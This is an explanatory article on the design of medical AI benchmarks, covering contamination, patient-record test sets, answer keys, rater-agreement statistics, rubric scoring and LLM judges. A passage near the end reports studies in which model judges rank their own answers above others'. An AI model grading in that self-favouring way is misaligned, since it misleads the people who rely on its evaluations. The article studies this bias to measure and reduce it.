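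The Glianorex questions are therefore most useful as a control. They can show how well a model can score through test technique on one kind of question, but they cannot measure its medical ability. A tester could learn more by asking experienced exam writers to invent an organ and write questions about it, then checking whether the models still scored well above 25%.

### What a fall after the cutoff can mean

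Time-split sets can also help detect memorisation, because a model that does worse on material published after its cutoff may have memorised some of the older material. Both LiveClin and LiveMedBench report results of this kind.

Wang and colleagues used their AI process to make 200 cases from each of the five half-years between early 2023 and mid-2025. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on the older cases and nearly 10 points lower on those published after its cutoff. Yan and colleagues compared each model's score on all of LiveMedBench with its score on the cases posted after its cutoff, or after its release if the cutoff was unknown. For 32 of 38 models (84%), the score on the later cases was lower, by at most 4.0 points.

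Both teams attribute these falls to a mixture of contamination and outdated knowledge. A third possibility is that the newer cases were harder.

The LiveClin result is too imprecise to decide between them. With 200 cases in each period, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 9.6 points, nearly as large as the fall itself. Measuring the fall from the highest of several earlier scores also exaggerates it. To save money, Wang and colleagues skipped the medical review for this test and did not balance the diseases, so the five sets may have differed in difficulty or in the number of faulty questions.

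Later LiveClin results suggest that one batch can be harder than another. Wang and colleagues tested nine models on new cases from July and August 2025. Compared with the first half of the year, all nine scored 1.3 or 1.4 points higher in July and between 1.2 and 1.4 points lower in August. Memorisation would be unlikely to raise and then lower every model's score together, but a change in difficulty could. However, the shifts are surprisingly uniform for models whose scores ranged from 9% to 36%, since chance alone should have made them vary more.

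LiveMedBench's figure of 84%, or 32 of 38 models, is weaker evidence than it looks. The models answered many of the same recent cases, so a harder batch would lower most of their scores at once. Their results therefore can't be treated as 38 separate experiments.

The size of the falls, on the other hand, is probably understated, because the full set includes the later cases. If s is the share of cases posted after a model's cutoff, then

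reported fall = (1 − s) × (score before the cutoff − score after it)

If half of the cases came after the cutoff, a reported fall of 4 points would mean a gap of 8 points between the older and newer cases.

Yan and colleagues tried to find the cause by letting six models consult retrieved medical literature while they answered cases from January 2026.

| Score (%) | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with retrieval |
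|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

Retrieval helped all six models. It recovered all of Qwen3 14B's loss but only about a seventh of GPT-5.2's. This suggests that missing knowledge explains much of the weaker models' loss, which would make memorisation of the older cases a less important explanation for them.

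However, Yan and colleagues do not report how much retrieval helps on older cases. If it helps just as much there, the models lacked medical knowledge in general, and the drop in performance on new cases still needs an explanation. The measured benefit of retrieval may also be inflated, because the validator had used the same kind of search to decide which physicians' advice to accept, so the models were looking up the sort of evidence that the reference answers already agreed with.

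Yan and colleagues' review of errors also suggests that missing knowledge is a poor explanation. GPT-4.1 classified the mistakes in the 100 lowest-scoring cases of several leading models. It attributed at most about 8% to gaps in knowledge and 35% to 48% to a failure to apply existing knowledge to the particular patient. But those cases came from the whole set, so the review could have missed knowledge gaps that mainly affected the newest cases.

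An older model could help separate these explanations. If both the earlier and later cases came after its training cutoff and it still scored lower on the later ones, the later cases were probably harder.

### How long a test set stays new

LiveMedBench can be "contamination-free", as Yan and colleagues call it in their title, only for a particular model and a particular group of cases. GPT-5.2's score of 39.2% covers every case since January 2023, including those posted before the model's training cutoff. Only the score on later cases supports a claim about unseen material.

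A test set also goes out of date as developers train new models. LiveClin's questions and the case reports behind them are public, so a model with a 2026 training cutoff may have been trained on both, even though the questions were new to the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

Wang and colleagues plan to replace the whole set every January and July. Each replacement is estimated to cost $53,500 and take about 11 days' work. Because a new edition may be easier or harder, they also plan to rerun the existing models on it. Otherwise, a newly released model could appear to beat an older one only because it was tested on easier cases. They cannot rerun some models, because the developers have withdrawn them.

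Exams age in the same way, but testers can't control when the next exam appears. Invented medicine stays usable until someone publishes the textbook or the questions, and then the tester has to invent new material. A score on any of these sets is much easier to interpret if the tester reports the dates of the items and each model's training cutoff.

### When models write and grade the questions

New test sets depend heavily on AI because having people write and check thousands of questions every few months would be too expensive. This can favour the models that helped to build the set, or others from the same company. OpenAI's o3 wrote, criticised and screened LiveClin's questions, and o3 and GPT-5 scored highest on it. GPT-4.1 graded LiveMedBench, where GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 took the top two places.

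In LiveClin, the screening step could have helped o3 directly. The copy of o3 that screened questions rejected any for which it could not work out how a test-taker would reach the recorded answer. Some of those questions were surely faulty, but others may have been sound and just too hard for o3, and removing those would raise o3's score more than a competitor's.

The effect is limited because screening removed only 223 of 2,092 cases. If o3 would have failed all 223, removing them would have raised a score of 32% to about 36%. An advantage that large is unlikely, since o3 would probably have solved some of them. But even a third of it would matter near the top of the table, where GPT-5 scored 35.5%, the open model InternVL-3.5 34.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 33.7%.

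The gap in LiveMedBench is much wider. GPT-5.1 scored 38.5%, ten points ahead of Grok 4.1, the best model from another company. The grader, GPT-4.1, may prefer answers written in a style like its own, but it did not favour all of OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 itself scored only 13.8%, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 16.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 17.0%. GPT-5.2 may be better at these cases, or its answers may cover more of the points on the rubric. Regrading the same answers with another company's model would show how much the choice of grader affects the scores.

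A tester can have models from two companies each write half of the questions, much as Griot and colleagues did with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The invented scores below show how to measure any advantage a model has on questions written by its own company's model.

| Score (%) | Questions written by model A | Questions written by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 74 |
| Model B | 75 | 76 |

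Model A leads by 5 points on its own questions and trails by 2 on model B's. Averaging the two results gives model A a lead of 1.5 points, which is a fairer estimate than either result alone. The 7-point difference between them suggests that each model gains about 3.5 points on questions it wrote.

This design cancels out an advantage specific to one writer, but it cannot detect clues that both writers leave and both models can use, as may have happened with the Glianorex. People need to write some of the questions to reveal those clues.

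## Building a test set from patient records and clinicians' questions

New exams and questions about invented medicine can show how much of a model's score comes from memorised questions or test technique, but not how the model would perform in a clinic. To test that, researchers need cases from clinical work, which are harder to obtain and easier to spoil than exam questions.

### Do exam scores predict clinical results?

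Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 clinical test results from 168 studies, covering 85 models, and compared them with the models' benchmark scores. MedQA predicted the clinical results best, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.59. The medical benchmarks correlated more strongly with one another, averaging 0.79.

However, much of the "clinical" evidence resembled exam questions. Two thirds of the results came from multiple-choice tests, and 39% came from board exams or quizzes. MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.76 with results on board exam questions and 0.54 with results on written patient cases. The correlation was 0.70 for diagnosis and only 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text.

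Some of the gap between 0.59 and 0.79 is probably noise. The clinical studies tested an average of 3.6 models on each task. With three models and no ties, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate about 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them. But their models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, and such a mixed group is easy to rank. MedQA is probably much less useful for predicting which of several models scoring 96% would do best in a clinic.

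Gong, Bang and colleagues, in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on tests based on clinical practice. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness.

That may be true, but these ranges are weak evidence for it, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and scoring as well as in subject. HealthBench's 60% is a share of the points available under its grading criteria, while 84% on an exam is a share of questions answered correctly. A model can also score low on an exam that involves no clinical work, simply because the questions are hard, as o1 did with 44.67% on MedXpertQA.

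A comparison that changes only the format is more informative. Gong and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case descriptions to 62.7% when models had to get the information through a conversation with the patient. Alaa and colleagues matched MedQA questions to patient notes with a similar aim.

### Defining the use

Before opening any patient records, the tester needs to decide who will use the model, for which patients, and at what point in their care. "Diagnosis" is too vague a description of the use, because a model helping a nurse at the emergency desk has a few lines of information, while one helping a specialist a week later has scans and blood results.

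Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *MedHELM*, listed 121 medical tasks and revised the list after a survey of 29 clinicians. The tasks include suggesting diagnoses, writing discharge notes, answering patients' messages and assigning billing codes. The published version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), tests nine models on 37 benchmarks under 22 headings. Fifteen of those headings have only one benchmark, so for many uses MedHELM still relies on a single dataset.

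The nine models' average scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 for writing clinical notes and from 0.53 to 0.63 for administration. Other language models graded most of the free-text work, while many of the remaining tasks required an exact match with a recorded answer. Because a score of 0.8 means different things under the two methods, the higher scores for notes do not show that the models were better at writing notes than at administration.

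### Choosing the cases

The NOHARM benchmark has the much narrower purpose of testing written advice to a primary care doctor who has asked a specialist about a patient. At Stanford Health Care, doctors ask these questions through electronic consultations, in which the specialist reads the patient's chart and replies without seeing the patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) turned some of these consultations into test cases.

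| Step | What Wu and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Collecting | Gathered 4,356 consultations from 2023 and 2024 |
| Selecting | Had three physicians read randomly drawn cases from ten specialties and pick 149 with enough detail and clinical significance |
| De-identifying | Rewrote each case so that nobody could trace it to the patient |
| Reviewing | Kept 100 cases, ten per specialty, that every specialist reviewer approved |
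| Varying | Made ten altered versions of each case that should not change the advice |
| Splitting | Released 30% of the cases and kept 70% private |

A model reads the case and writes a plan. To grade the plan, Wu and colleagues compiled 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and had three physicians rate each one from 1 to 9. Omitting an action that all three rated 9, or recommending one that all three rated 1, counts as a severe error.

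In results updated in 2026, individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases, which is a useful baseline, like the 25% score expected from guessing on a four-option exam.

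Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these rates do not estimate how often the models would make severe errors across all 4,356 consultations. The physicians were looking for significant cases, and the sample had an equal number from each specialty, which does not match the mix that doctors send. Doctors also tend to answer easy questions themselves, so electronic consultations leave out most of primary care.

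An invented example shows how much case selection can matter. Suppose 900 of a clinic's 1,000 consultations are routine and 100 are puzzling, and a model gives good advice on 95% of the routine ones and 60% of the puzzling ones. Its true score for the clinic is 91.5%. If physicians pick the cases they remember, half of the test set might be puzzling, and the model would then score 77.5%.

The simplest protection against selective choice of patients is to include every eligible patient over a set period, or a random sample of them. *An explainable multi-agent system for syncope diagnosis and prognosis in the emergency department* (Furlan, 2026) included 266 consecutive patients admitted to three hospitals for syncope, or fainting, so nobody could leave out a patient for having a dull or confusing history.

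Consecutive sampling yields too few cases of rare conditions. If 1% of patients have a dangerous cause, 500 consecutive patients will include about five such patients. A tester can include more, as long as they record the sampling rates. In the example above, weighting the two groups by their real shares (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60) corrects the 77.5% to 91.5%. Cases that someone picked from memory can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows what share of similar cases was left out.

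Even a well-chosen set of 100 cases can miss a rare failure. If a model gives dangerous advice in one case out of 200, there is a 61% chance that none of the 100 will reveal it.

### Fixing what the clinician knew

The model's input should include only what the clinician knew when making the decision, because entries added to the hospital record later often contain the answer.

Suppose a woman with chest pain is found to have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. A careful tester deletes the diagnosis from her discharge summary. But the doctor who wrote the summary already knew about the clot, and probably mentioned her long flight and swollen calf while leaving out details that pointed to other diagnoses. The list of discharge drugs may also include a blood thinner. A model could get the case right from these clues, which the doctor who first saw her did not have in that form.

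A safer method is to build the case from timestamped entries and drop everything filed after the decision. Some notes need checking by hand, because a doctor may open a note in the morning and finish it at night. The tester can also look for leaks by giving a model only one part of the case, such as the drug list. If the model names the correct diagnosis far more often than the diagnosis's frequency would predict, the list may reveal the answer.

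The opposite mistake is to grade a model on information it never received. Bedi and colleagues found this in a benchmark for summarising radiology reports, where some reference answers contained facts from elsewhere in the patient's record. Removing the affected items did not change the ranking of models, which they attribute to their grading method, because it used the reference answers only when needed. A grader that followed the reference answers closely would have penalised models for leaving out facts that were not in their input.

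In NOHARM, the primary care doctor's question is a natural cut-off because the doctor wrote it before the specialist replied. But in 61% of cases, the reviewers made small changes to the recommendations or added missing details to the case. A reviewer who has read the recommended answer knows which details matter and may add those. Wu and colleagues accept that the added information may have improved the scores of both models and physicians.

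Another approach is to make the model ask for the information. Ferber and colleagues did this in a 2026 *Nature* study of MIRA, a system that takes histories, orders tests and writes treatment plans inside a simulated hospital record. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, they tested MIRA on more than 500 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. A second AI agent played the patient and shared only information from the real record.

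With this design, MIRA doesn't have to see a scan result until it has ordered the scan. But a record contains results only for tests that the original doctors ordered. If a model asks for a sensible scan that the patient never had, the simulation has no true result to give. Nor does the simulated patient have a true answer about a symptom that nobody wrote down. A model that investigates a case differently from the original doctors may therefore get less information, even if its approach is better.

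### Splitting by patient, site and date

Splitting the records at random is not enough to hold out the test cases, because one patient can have several visits.

Suppose a program randomly assigns 90% of visits to training and 10% to testing, and one patient has five visits. If one of these visits is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%. The training notes may already give the patient's diagnosis. Assigning all of a patient's visits to the same set prevents this.

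Altered versions of the same case also need to stay together when a test set is split into public and private parts. NOHARM's 1,100 tasks are 100 cases in 11 versions each. Wu and colleagues trained a model on the public part using 330 examples, which matches 30 cases with all 11 versions kept together. Making a random 30% of the 1,100 tasks public would instead have left about 97% of the private tasks with at least one near-copy in the public part.

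The versions also add much less statistical information than 1,100 separate cases would. Wu and colleagues report that scores on versions of one case have a correlation ρ of between 0.5 and 0.85. With 11 versions per case, the equivalent number of independent tasks is

effective number = 1,100 / (1 + 10ρ)

which gives between 116 and 183. Wu and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole cases when they calculate confidence intervals. The extra versions are still useful for testing whether a model's advice is stable, and every model did worse when irrelevant details changed.

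Wu and colleagues deliberately created memorisation to see what it would look like. They gave one model the public cases and recommended answers in its prompt, and trained a smaller model on them. Both got nearly perfect scores on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed this pattern, and their public and private scores had a correlation of 0.95.

This is good evidence against wholesale memorisation, but a small advantage on the public cases would be harder to detect. If the standard deviation of scores across cases were 20 points, the difference between a model's average on 30 public cases and its average on 70 private ones would have a margin of error of about 9 points. Comparing this difference across models would narrow the margin, since all the models are tested on the same cases.

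Splitting records by site and date tests how well a result holds at other hospitals and in later years. A model tuned on one hospital's notes may learn templates and abbreviations that will not help it elsewhere. One tuned on notes from 2023 may learn habits that doctors had dropped by 2026. To support a claim about future patients at another hospital, a tester should hold out both the most recent records and all records from at least one hospital.

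### Protecting patients

One common way for a hospital to de-identify records under US privacy law is to remove 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, phone numbers and all dates more specific than a year. This is difficult in free text, where a program that deletes names may miss a nickname or a phrase such as "the mayor's wife". A rare disease in a small town can also identify someone even if no name appears.

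Wu and colleagues went further and had physicians rewrite the cases, changing exact ages, lab values, drugs and past illnesses that did not affect the advice. This protects patients' privacy better, but a careless change can alter the correct advice. Changing a patient's age from 64 to 66, for example, adds a point to the usual score for stroke risk in atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, and may change whether the patient should take a blood thinner. NOHARM's specialists reviewed the cases after the rewriting, so their approval applies to the version given to the models. A tester who rewrites cases after the review would have to repeat the review.

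The work also needs approval from an ethics board, whose decisions include whether researchers may use the records without asking each patient. Stanford's board approved NOHARM's data handling and separately approved a trial in which 101 physicians worked through the cases. Physicians with AI assistance outscored those using conventional resources, but they did not outscore the leading models alone.

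Permission to study records does not automatically include permission to send them to an AI company. Bedi and colleagues ran their tests on computers that met the requirements of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* ran the whole system on local machines. A hospital working under such limits may be able to test only models that it can run itself or that a contract covers, so the comparison may leave out the strongest commercial model. Rewritten cases can be shared more freely, though Wu and colleagues still asked the makers of the clinical search tools not to retain them, to keep the benchmark from leaking.

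MedHELM has 37 benchmarks, of which 16 are public, seven are gated and 14 are private, partly for privacy reasons. Outside researchers can submit a model for the MedHELM team to run on the private data in its own secure environment. *Holistic evaluation* suggests that the private sets can help show whether results on public data generalise to unseen data.

A simple comparison of public and private scores would not show whether a model had memorised the public data. Bedi and colleagues worked with Stanford's hospital system to create private datasets for administrative work, such as scheduling and sorting referrals, because no benchmark data existed for those tasks. A model that had memorised nothing could still score lower on the private sets because the work is different. A better check would use a public and a private dataset for the same task, with the same grading.

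### Is MIMIC still held out?

MIMIC-IV contains de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement not to share the data before they can access it, although The Decoder calls the dataset public. Like a question bank's paywall, these conditions make contamination less likely but cannot rule it out.

Many research groups have copies of the records, and some have good reasons to train models on them. ClinicalBERT, a language model from 2019, was trained on notes from an earlier version of MIMIC. A user may also have broken the agreement by pasting records into a chatbot. Evaluators therefore have to determine separately for each model whether MIMIC-IV is held out.

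A system can also become fitted to MIMIC even if no model was trained on it. *On-premise medical AI agents* adapted MIRA's framework and tested the result on more cases from MIMIC-IV. This is a normal way to build on earlier research, but if successive teams keep whatever works best on MIMIC, they will partly be selecting designs that suit this one database. The paper's tests on VivaBench, a separate set of cases, are a better guide to how the approach works elsewhere.

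Waiting for newer MIMIC records would not easily solve the problem. To protect patients, the database shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random amount and gives only a range of about three years for the real ones. A tester therefore can't use the dates to select admissions after a particular month, and the admissions are also older than the knowledge cutoffs of current models.

MIMIC is still valuable because other researchers can repeat a test on the same patients, which they can rarely do with a hospital's private records. It makes most sense as a shared development set, with a final test on records from somewhere else. UCLA Health's *AI model converts hospital records into text for better emergency care decisions* describes a system that researchers tested on more than 1.3 million emergency visits from MIMIC and UCLA's own data. Exposure to MIMIC alone could not explain a good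 result on the UCLA patients, provided the researchers had not also used those patients to build the system.

### One hospital is one source

Like a publisher's question bank, a hospital is a single source, with its own mix of patients, note templates and test-ordering habits.

Wu and colleagues tried to limit this by having specialists from several institutions review the cases, which helps keep Stanford's local practices out of the recommended answers. But the patients and the doctors' questions still come from Stanford, and the specialists worked mainly in academic hospitals. MedHELM's newly created private datasets also come from Stanford, so a company that confirmed its NOHARM result on them would have tested a different task in the same health system.

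Spreading the same number of cases over several hospitals gives a better estimate of a model's average performance across hospitals. If s is the standard deviation of its true accuracy between hospitals, k the number of hospitals and n the total number of cases, the standard error is roughly

SE = √(s²/k + p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's accuracy averages 80% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5 points between them, a test set of 600 cases from one hospital estimates that average with a standard error of 5.3 points. Using 6,000 cases from the same hospital reduces the error only to 5.0 points, while using 100 cases from each of six hospitals reduces it to 2.6.

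The results for each hospital should appear separately, because a pooled score can hide a hospital where the model fails. Testing at three hospitals, as in Furlan's study, can reveal a large problem but can't closely predict the result at a fourth. If their scores varied as much as those of the five invented question banks in the earlier example, the prediction interval for another hospital would be about 21 points either way. Three large teaching hospitals would also be a poor guide to a rural clinic, however narrow the interval.

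Testers should use the same definitions at every site, as Wong and colleagues did for sepsis, so that a difference in scores does not simply reflect a difference in record-keeping. If they need to tune the system, they can tune it on all but one hospital, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until each hospital has been the test site once.

Sets of clinicians' questions need the same caution, because two of them, RCQ and Real-POCQi, produced opposite results. If a hospital only wants to know whether a model will work on its own wards, a recent, representative sample of its own patients is more useful than a larger set from six other hospitals.

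## Setting the answer key, the graders and the human comparison

After choosing the cases, the tester has to decide which answers count as correct.

### Where the correct answer comes from

The usual sources are an examining body's key, a diagnosis that later tests confirmed, a clinical guideline and a panel of physicians.

The examining body's answer key is the obvious choice for exam questions because it is free and candidates who lose marks to errors have a strong reason to challenge them. The tester should still wait for the final version, because a key can change late, as Brazil's 2026 key did.

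A confirmed diagnosis is a good answer key for which disease a patient has, because it depends less on opinion, but a poor one for what the doctor should have done. Suppose a woman with chest pain has a 10% chance of a blood clot in the lung, and a scan finds nothing. Ordering the scan was still right, but a key based on the outcome would mark a model wrong for suspecting a clot. Confirmed diagnoses also exist only for patients whose doctors ran the deciding test, so a test set built on them leaves out the many people who get better without learning what they had.

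Anyone can look up what a guideline recommends, but guidelines are written for typical patients and differ between countries. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench for Japan, for example by replacing American blood-pressure stages with Japanese ones. They graded 18 models with both the adapted criteria and a plain translation of the originals. The verdict differed on 17.7% of the criteria they had changed, compared with 7.3% when they simply repeated the grading. The two versions ranked the models similarly, so grading by a foreign guideline can produce many wrong verdicts on individual answers without much effect on the ranking.

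When no test or guideline settles the right advice, physicians have to decide what it is. Using physicians is the most expensive option, and the result depends on which ones the tester recruits.

### Running a panel

A sound procedure has four steps:

1. Give each physician the same information as the model, and have them answer alone, without seeing any model's answer.
2. Put the answers on which they agree into the key.
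3. Have the physicians discuss the rest, or ask another specialist to decide, and keep a record of the original votes.
4. Remove or label the items that remain in dispute.

If the physicians start with a discussion, the most senior or confident one may sway the others, and nobody can later work out how much they disagreed.

Hisada and colleagues used a less labor-intensive version. For each case, one specialist revised a language model's draft. Two physicians who had not worked on the case then reviewed it separately, without knowing which parts came from the model. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria, and a group led by physician co-authors settled the rest. The 93.6% figure probably overstates the consensus, because approving a reasonable criterion is easier than independently coming up with the same one. When the same physicians judged whether a model's answer met each criterion, they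 agreed only 75.6% of the time.

Removing disputed items makes the key more reliable but changes what the test measures. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted errors in models' answers and asked pairs of clinicians whether each error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The pairs agreed on 81 of 117 errors, or 69%. Leaving out four of the 13 types of error raised agreement to 84%, so the clinicians had agreed on only about 13 of the 36 errors left out.

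Two of those four types were overconfidence and sending patients to hospital unnecessarily. Farrow and colleagues excluded them solely to locate the disagreement. A test set that permanently excluded them would have a less disputed answer key, but it could no longer show whether a model sends healthy people to an emergency department.

Keeping disputed items and reporting them separately is often better than dropping them. The tester can also give partial credit. If two of three physicians would admit a patient and the third would arrange a visit the next day, admission could earn two thirds of a point and the next-day visit one third.

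### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict, can be high by chance. Two physicians who each accept 96% of answers at random will agree about 92% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each physician accepts an answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

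Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two graders, missing verdicts and ordered scales, where scores of 7 and 8 count as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 8. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the graders accept. This estimate is small when they accept nearly all answers.

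In the invented example below, two physicians each judge 100 answers from a strong model and 100 from a weaker one.

| | Strong model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians accept | 93 | 47 |
| Only the first accepts | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second accepts | 3 | 3 |
| Both reject | 1 | 47 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

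For the strong model, each physician accepts 96 answers, so chance agreement is 0.96² + 0.04², or 0.923. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or 0.22. Kappa is also unstable, because if both physicians had accepted the one answer they both rejected, it would fall to −0.03 while raw agreement stayed at 94%. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives similar cases of high agreement with a negative kappa.

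*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends a statistic such as AC1 when one verdict makes up more than 60% of the total. However, the low kappa in the example reflects the fact that the physicians rejected seven answers between them and agreed on only one of those. That is a serious problem if the test is meant to find unsafe answers, and an AC1 of 0.94 does not reveal it. Publishing the four counts lets readers see both the high overall agreement and the low agreement on rejected answers.

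The same thing happened with LiveMedBench, the set of cases from medical websites. One physician approved 97.95% of the patient descriptions and the other approved all of them. Yan and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.979 for these ratings, but kappa is exactly 0, because when one physician approves everything, the two agree only as often as chance predicts.

Yan and colleagues call an AC1 above 0.8 "almost perfect", using a scale that Landis and Koch published for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that this scale does not suit AC1. The choice of statistic can change the label. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial").

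A low kappa can reflect real disagreement rather than lopsided verdicts. The physicians in Hisada and colleagues' study disagreed on about a quarter of the judgements. Their raw agreement of 75.6% and kappa of 0.51 imply chance agreement of about 50%.

### Scoring a free-text answer

HealthBench grades free-text answers against a separate rubric for each conversation. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to produce the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The rubrics cover accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction following.

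Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI search summaries on about 3,500 of the conversations, which had a median of 12 criteria each. About 30% of the criteria described something to avoid.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score for one conversation is

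score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a patient realises in the morning that they forgot last night's warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks a model what to do. It replies, "Skip the dose you missed and take tonight's at the usual time. Make a note of it and tell your clinic." The rubric below is invented, except that the last criterion is based on a real one.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
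|---|---|---|
| Says to skip the missed dose and take the next one as usual | +8 | Yes |
| Lists signs of bleeding or a clot that need urgent help | +6 | No |
| Says to record the missed dose and tell the clinic | +4 | Yes |
| Asks whether the patient has missed other doses | +2 | No |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | No |

The answer earns 12 of the 20 positive points, or 60%. A reply that recommended taking a double dose and telling the clinic would score (4 − 8)/20, or −20%. HealthBench keeps that negative score when it averages the conversations, and limits only the final average to between 0 and 100%. Yan and colleagues' formula raises each negative score to zero before averaging, so a reply with dangerous advice never scores lower than a blank one.

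### Errors that the rubric does not mention

The 60% answer would have scored the same if it had added that ibuprofen is a safe painkiller to take with warfarin. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding, but no criterion covers ibuprofen.

Farrow and colleagues tested how often this happens by scoring answers before and after they planted an error. On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, the score most often stayed the same. On a 500-question sample of HealthBench, the original answer scored higher than the altered one only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. The result for HealthBench Professional was close to chance, perhaps because its questions average 2.16 criteria, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench sample. Wrong doses were among the errors that the rubrics missed most, although clinicians readily agreed that these mattered.

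These errors were artificial and may be easier or harder to catch than the ones models make on their own. But the problem comes from the rubric's design, because nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against search results. In 380 cases where the rubric score had not changed, this caught about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, so a physician would still have to sort real errors from false alarms.

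### Checking the model that grades

HealthBench compares GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' using macro-F1. The F1 score for "met" is twice the number of "met" verdicts the two graders share, divided by the number each gave, added together. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. For the strong model in the earlier example, the two F1 scores are 0.97 and 0.25, so macro-F1 is 0.61.

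Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's check on 3,000 physician-graded examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (macro-F1 of 0.707 and 0.681, respectively), but that is a low standard when physicians disagree so much. On LiveMedBench, the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.89, while GPT-4.1's agreement with them was only 0.76. The choice of physicians also matters. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tests models in Chinese, the same automated grader scored 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another.

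A detailed rubric seems to help. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's rubric scores correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a language model that gave each answer one overall mark. Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 50 cases.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A language model that grades other models' answers, usually called an LLM judge, may prefer answers from its own developer's models. To measure this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from physicians. The same models then ranked all the answers without being told which model had written each one. The study compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' average ranking of that answer, which keeps answer quality constant.

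All eight judge models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. They did so with or without a list of five broad criteria, such as accuracy and completeness. The preference was slightly weaker when the judges were told who wrote each answer, so hiding names doesn't remove it. A model that wrongly recommends a drug as safe may make the same error when it judges that answer.

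HealthBench's specific criteria limit self-preference but do not remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on HealthBench and found that self-preference could shift a model's score by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points, which is more than GPT-6 Astra's 2.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5 on HealthBench Professional in September 2026.

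The bias varied between models. GPT-5 was 1.54 times as likely to give undeserved credit to its own answers as to those from unrelated models, while Llama 4 Maverick was only 0.71 times as likely. Pombal and colleagues had no physicians' verdicts for this comparison and used a majority vote of five models instead, so it would not detect any preference those five models share.

Using judges from several developers reduces the bias. If one judge in five overrates an answer by 4 points and the others are unbiased, the average is 0.8 points too high. In a test with answers that a program could check, Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five judges was less biased than the individual judges, though some bias remained. It is cleanest to use judges whose developers have no model in the comparison.

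Model judges from different companies may still favor the same style. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models favored AI-written clinical answers over human ones, mainly because of their length and wording. Only comparison with human graders can reveal a preference that all the model judges share. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, had three models from different developers and a panel of physicians regrade the same 200 cases.

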